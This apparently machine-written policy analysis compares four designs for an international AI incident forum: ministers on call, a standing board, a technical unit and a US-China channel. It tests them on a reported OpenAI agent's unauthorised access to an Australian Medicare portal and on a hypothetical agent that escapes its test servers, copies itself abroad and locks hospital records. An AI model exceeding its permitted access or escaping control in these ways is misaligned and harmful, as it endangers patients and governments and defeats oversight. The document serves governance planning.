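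The nearest thing to a technical unit is a voluntary pilot that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed in October. Countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses, starting with common categories and a secure way to report, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). In a 2024 statement reprinted in Gardels' *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Chinese and Western AI scientists had already called for an international body of national AI safety authorities, and for experts and those authorities to set up incident reporting and contingency plans.

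The fourth design uses the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September, but also requires them to send other governments a summary of any alert.

| | Ministers on call | Standing board | Technical unit | US-China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who meets | Ministers, for one matter | National officials, every two weeks | 40 permanent specialists, with ministers when needed | Officials of the two governments |
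| Members | 30 states, including the US but not China | The same 30 | The same 30 | The US and China |
| Convening right | Five members together; ministers meet within seven days | Any member; the board meets within 24 hours | Any member can start technical talks within 24 hours; five members or the unit's head can call ministers to a video meeting within another 24 | Either side can send an alert, but talks need both |
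| Voting rule | Consensus | One vote each; simple majority for requests for information, two-thirds for findings | None for the unit's findings; ministers sign statements individually | Both must agree |
| Access to evidence | What the host state and the victim bring | The host state's answers to the board's questions | Developers notify the unit and the affected state together; the unit's staff can check logs at the developer's offices | What each government chooses to report; others get a summary within 30 days |

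The numbers are assumptions, and founders could choose others. All the designs except the US-China channel have the same members, so any differences among those designs come from their form. The technical unit's access depends on voluntary agreements with developers, because no treaty obliges them to open their logs.

### Five tests

| | Ministers on call | Standing board | Technical unit | US-China channel |
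|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Poor | Fair | Good | Good for two governments, poor for the rest |
| Access to evidence | Poor | Fair | Good if developers cooperate | Poor for the rest |
| A weak state can raise a matter | Fair | Good | Good | No |
| Resistance to capture | Fair | Fair at best | Fair | Poor |
| Washington joins | Possible | Unlikely | Unlikely at first | Already agreed to the channel, though not to brief others |

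Ministers on call are slow mainly because nobody is on duty. Officials on a board can call one another immediately, but they need permission from their governments before sharing anything sensitive. A technical unit with a duty officer can pass on a warning within an hour. The US-China channel might be just as fast, but only between Washington and Beijing.

For obtaining evidence, a board's one advantage over ministers on call is that it can repeat a question every two weeks until it gets an answer. But the host state can still refuse. Even Andrew Bailey, who runs the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board, has had to ask for access to the latest American models, according to Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială*.

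The technical unit does better because developers report to it directly. Some developers might agree to do so. At President Macron's meeting in November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and four other companies signed a text supporting better incident reporting, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French announcement mentioned no timetable or penalties.

The unit's staff could check a developer's account but not repeat its investigation. The unit's budget of about $10 million a year would have paid for less than 20 days of OpenAI's inquiry into its own agents. The staff would instead have to examine samples of the developer's records and compare them with the victim's logs.

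A weak state can start technical talks or a board session by itself, but it needs four partners to call a meeting of ministers. It cannot raise anything through the US-China channel. It can always complain to the company, which worked for Australia. *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (Anews, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised an Australian task force with independent experts. A country with a smaller market might get only an apology.

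None of the designs resists capture well. A board that relies on the host state's answers could end up like the wartime committee in Montevideo, though 30 members are harder to steer than seven. The unit publishes findings without a vote, so the dominant state has fewer votes to influence, but its specialists may hope to return to the companies they examine. Ministers on call have no permanent staff to win over, but the government that organises a meeting also writes its papers. The US-China channel resists capture least because the two strongest states control all of it.

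The US might accept ministers on call because meetings would be rare and the consensus rule would let it block any statement. A permanent board would look most like the global regulation that President Trump has rejected. The technical unit has a better chance in the long run because it could start without the US, which could join later.

Overall, the technical unit ranks first, the board second, ministers on call third and the US-China channel last. But for anyone who thinks a forum without the United States is worthless, ministers on call rank ahead of the board, and the US-China channel may be the only realistic option.

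### The Medicare case under each design

The table assumes that each design had been running since the start of June 2026, and that OpenAI still found the breach by 12 August and reported it on 10 September. Under every design, nobody outside the company would have known about the breach before 10 September. The table compares what would have happened after that with the timeline in Information Age. All dates are Australian.

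| Date | What happened | Ministers on call | Standing board | Technical unit | US-China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 10 Sept | OpenAI's email arrived in a public inbox | No change | No change | The duty officer reads a copy and telephones Australia's contact point | No change |
| Fri 11 Sept | Services Australia read the email | No change | No change | Australian and unit specialists question OpenAI | No change |
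| Mon 14 Sept | Staff began checking the fault | No change | No change | All 30 members get a warning that does not name the victim | No change |
| Tue 15 and Wed 16 Sept | Staff confirmed the fault; the signals directorate contacted OpenAI | No change | Australia could now tell the other members, including the US | The unit compares the case with the Hugging Face break-in | No change |
| Sat 19 Sept | The prime minister's office heard | Australia starts looking for four partners | Australia is more likely to raise it now; the board meets by Sunday | The prime minister's office has known for about a week | No change |
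| Tue 22 Sept | OpenAI gave a technical briefing | No meeting yet | Washington may pass on answers from OpenAI | The unit checks OpenAI's answers against its logs | No change |
| Thu 24 Sept | Albanese announced the breach | Ministers might meet in New York, where leaders had gathered | Members already know | Members already know | Other governments hear it from Albanese |

The technical unit would have saved Australia about eight days if the national contact point had told the prime minister's office promptly. The board would have helped other countries more than Australia, because they could have asked OpenAI about their own systems several days before the public announcement. But Services Australia had graded the incident as low impact, so its officials might not have raised it with foreigners before their own ministers became involved.

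Ministers on call would have contributed very little, because Australia would already have had its briefing from OpenAI by the time they met. Ministers without staff may also not know what to ask. According to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), Marles said that Altman had not mentioned the breach when the two met that month.

The US-China channel would probably have carried no alert, because the breach affected neither country's systems and no federal law required OpenAI to report it. Even if Washington had alerted Beijing on 10 September, the summary for other governments would not have been due until 10 October, 16 days after Albanese's announcement.

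Access to logs matters because a company's account of an incident can change. OpenAI said in its first email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. On 18 September a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this almost word for word. Ten days later the company published *How we will do better for Australia*, in which, according to Anews's summary, it said the model did access credentials. The company may have learned more in between, or used the word differently. Either way, ministers or a board would have passed the earlier statement on to every member. The unit's specialists could at least have asked to see the records behind it.

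Still, a reporting deadline would have helped Australia more than any of the four designs. If developers had been required to report unauthorised access within 72 hours of recording it, OpenAI's notice would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. With both a unit and a deadline, the prime minister's office could have known by about 16 August, 58 days after the breach instead of 92.

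Without a deadline, the unit would depend on each company's own rules. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI's reporting framework puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track". The security reasons for delay apply to publication, but much less to privately warning the victim.

The remaining delay is the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, a unit might have shortened it by sending members the network addresses the agents used and asking them to search their logs. This would have worked only if the Medicare agent had used the same addresses.

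### An incident that spreads in hours

The Medicare breach developed slowly and did little harm. The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 was much faster. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries in a single day, according to Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. Some British hospital trusts shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them early enough.

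Suppose an AI agent spread at that speed. At midnight GMT on a Saturday, an experimental agent escapes from an American company's test servers, copies itself to rented computers in several countries and begins locking hospital records. Two hours later, hospitals in Singapore and Australia cannot open their files. At hour 4, the company realises its agent is responsible and tells the US government. Copies reach Germany, Kenya and China at hour 6. At hour 10, the company has a command that stops the agent, but each hospital has to run it.

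The times below are estimates based on the rules of each design.

| | Ministers on call | Standing board | Technical unit | US-China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone links the first two countries' cases | Nobody is on duty to do it | Hour 8, by telephone | Hour 3 | Nobody has this task |
| Governments learn whose agent it is | When the company or Washington announces it | Hour 12, after Washington clears the message | Hour 5 | Beijing at hour 5, others later |
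| The stop command arrives | Through the company or national cyber agencies | Hour 14 | Hour 10 | Beijing at hour 11 |
| Governments confer | Monday at the earliest | Officials by hour 26 | Ministers by hour 29 | The two leaders can telephone at any time |

WannaCry spread at an average of about 8,300 computers an hour. At that rate, the agent could reach another 58,000 machines in the seven hours between the unit's warning and the board's. A faster warning would save only some of them, since many hospitals have few technicians working on a Saturday.

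The technical unit still comes first, but the US-China channel moves from last place to second. When hospital computers in China begin to fail, Chinese officials might mistake an American accident for an attack. An alert at hour 5 would reach them an hour before the agent reached China. Preventing retaliation between two nuclear powers could matter more than everything else the forum does that weekend. But the channel is still the worst design for Kenya, which gets no warning until Washington or Beijing decides to share one.

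The ranking would change again if the agent came from a Chinese company. The unit could link the victims' reports but would have no agreement with the developer, and the board would have no Chinese member to question. The channel would be the only one of the four designs with a direct line to the host state, and the US government would decide which of its allies to tell.

A third variation would weaken the unit. If American officials suspected sabotage, they might classify the company's logs and tell it to stop talking to foreigners. The unit and the board would then both have to rely on victims' reports. The unit would still link those reports faster but would lose its main advantage over the board.

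An independent researcher, not an international forum, stopped WannaCry on the evening of the first day by buying a domain name, while private companies and Britain's new cyber security centre shared information informally. A similar response might not stop an escaped AI agent, because the necessary records might exist only at its developer. Outsiders could study WannaCry's code, and it exploited a known flaw that Microsoft had repaired two months earlier. Wilkinson and colleagues note that WannaCry led to little new international governance, because no institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready.

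### Four objections

Critics of a standing board have good reason, given the historical cases, to say that the dominant state will capture it. Voting rules alone will not prevent this, because the host state can influence a board by answering some members faster than others. One partial remedy is to publish each year how long each member waited for answers. The record would show, for example, if Britain usually waited two days and Kenya thirty. It would also show whether a technical unit was treating some developers more gently than others.

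Ministers will arrive too late to contain a fast incident, but that job belongs with the technical unit's specialists, who can send out a stop command without a political decision. Ministers are needed afterwards to decide whether to suspend the product, whom to hold responsible and what to tell the public. Some political decisions cannot wait even a day, such as ordering a cloud company to disconnect thousands of customers. Governments would have to decide beforehand which official can give that order, as Wilkinson and colleagues recommend.

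A third objection is that a forum that cannot enforce anything would be ineffective. The Financial Action Task Force, which governments set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, cannot fine a country, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become more cautious about doing business with them. A finding that a developer had hidden an incident could work in a similar way if governments and hospitals then stopped buying its products. The scientists whose statement Gardels reprints went further and suggested making market access conditional on meeting global standards.

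The task force has most influence over countries that need foreign banks more than those banks need them, but American developers are in a stronger position than those countries because many governments have no comparable product to switch to. A forum without enforcement would therefore work best on companies losing customers to rivals and worst on a developer with a long lead.

The last objection is that the United States will not take part. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that it has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI companies when it can regulate them at home. This is a stronger argument against a treaty than against consultation, which sets no limits. But even a light commitment might not last. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former OECD chief of staff, reports that Trump withdrew from the OECD's agreement on a 15 percent minimum corporate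 tax as soon as he returned to office.

President Alexander Stubb of Finland would personally prefer a UN institution similar to the IAEA, but he left the form undecided in the Finnish-Norwegian call so that objections to the UN would not stop the initiative, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). He hopes that the United States and China will both join. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, sees the G7 and G20 as more focused places to continue the discussion.

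The United States might be more willing to join a forum that it led. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). The forum's founders could offer the United States the chair and a large say in appointments. But such a forum would be easier to capture and less useful to a state with a complaint about an American company.

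They could also start without the United States. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) favours small gatherings that build support for solutions which larger ones can adopt later. American absence would hurt a board that depends on the host state's answers more than a technical unit, because the board would have nobody to ask about an American incident. A technical unit would lose the US government's help in compelling a developer, and the developer might stop reporting if Washington objected, but the unit could still collect reports from victims and willing companies. Australia, for example, got its answers about the Medicare breach from OpenAI.

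### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues think rapid progress on AI governance may become possible only when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious for governments and companies to ignore. Events so far mostly support this view. Governments did create the UN's Global Dialogue on AI without a disaster, but it meets for two days a year, negotiates nothing and received no new money from the UN's regular budget (Camelli and de Mooij, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). The incidents of summer 2026 were small crises, and governments have responded mainly with statements. Carney proposed sharing lessons from AI incidents at the Shenzhen summit in November, but the Canadian account of his talks with Xi includes no mechanism or timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026).

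The IPS Journal article is more optimistic about speed. It notes that governments quickly created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and argues that they can do the same for AI if they concentrate on what the new body has to do. It also cites the Financial Action Task Force, which dealt with a long-standing problem rather than a sudden shock, so a disaster may not be essential. But the strongest states wanted both of those bodies, and the same cannot be said of an AI incident forum.

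A crisis might not produce a forum either. Wilkinson and colleagues compare WannaCry with the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2008, banks were failing in all the major economies, experts understood how the crisis spread, and central banks and the G20 already existed. Governments then turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board. Covid did enormous damage but led to little lasting cooperation, because governments disputed where the virus came from and blamed one another.

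Three cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that the type of crisis matters. If an accident at an American company mainly hurt other countries, it would resemble Covid more than 2008. Other governments would blame the United States, which might then cooperate less. An incident that shut down hospitals in America, China and Europe on the same day would give all of them a reason to set up a forum.

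Even then, governments would have little time to design one. Countries that had little part in the negotiations after 2008 had to live with rules that others wrote, and the same could happen to any state that arrives at an AI crisis without a proposal. Several things could be ready beforehand:

- A draft agreement. An American-led proposal to phase down certain greenhouse gases was ready years before governments adopted it at Kigali in 2016. A draft for an incident forum could fix its purpose and convening right, and leave the rules on evidence in separate parts that states could accept later.
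- A list of contact points that someone answers at night, and a common form for reports. Singapore's pilot would be a good place to try both.
- A formal crisis role for national AI institutes, with enough money and staff who already have security clearance.
- Agreements with developers to preserve logs after an incident, along with a tested way to stop an agent that is running on somebody else's computers.
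- Protocols inside existing organisations. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and that the UN's technology office could prepare for incidents that cross borders.

Most of this does not need the American government's consent, though the agreements with developers need the companies' consent. Rehearsals would also cost little. Officials could send OpenAI's email of 10 September to each member's contact point without warning at 2.42 in the morning, and measure how long it takes to reach a minister.
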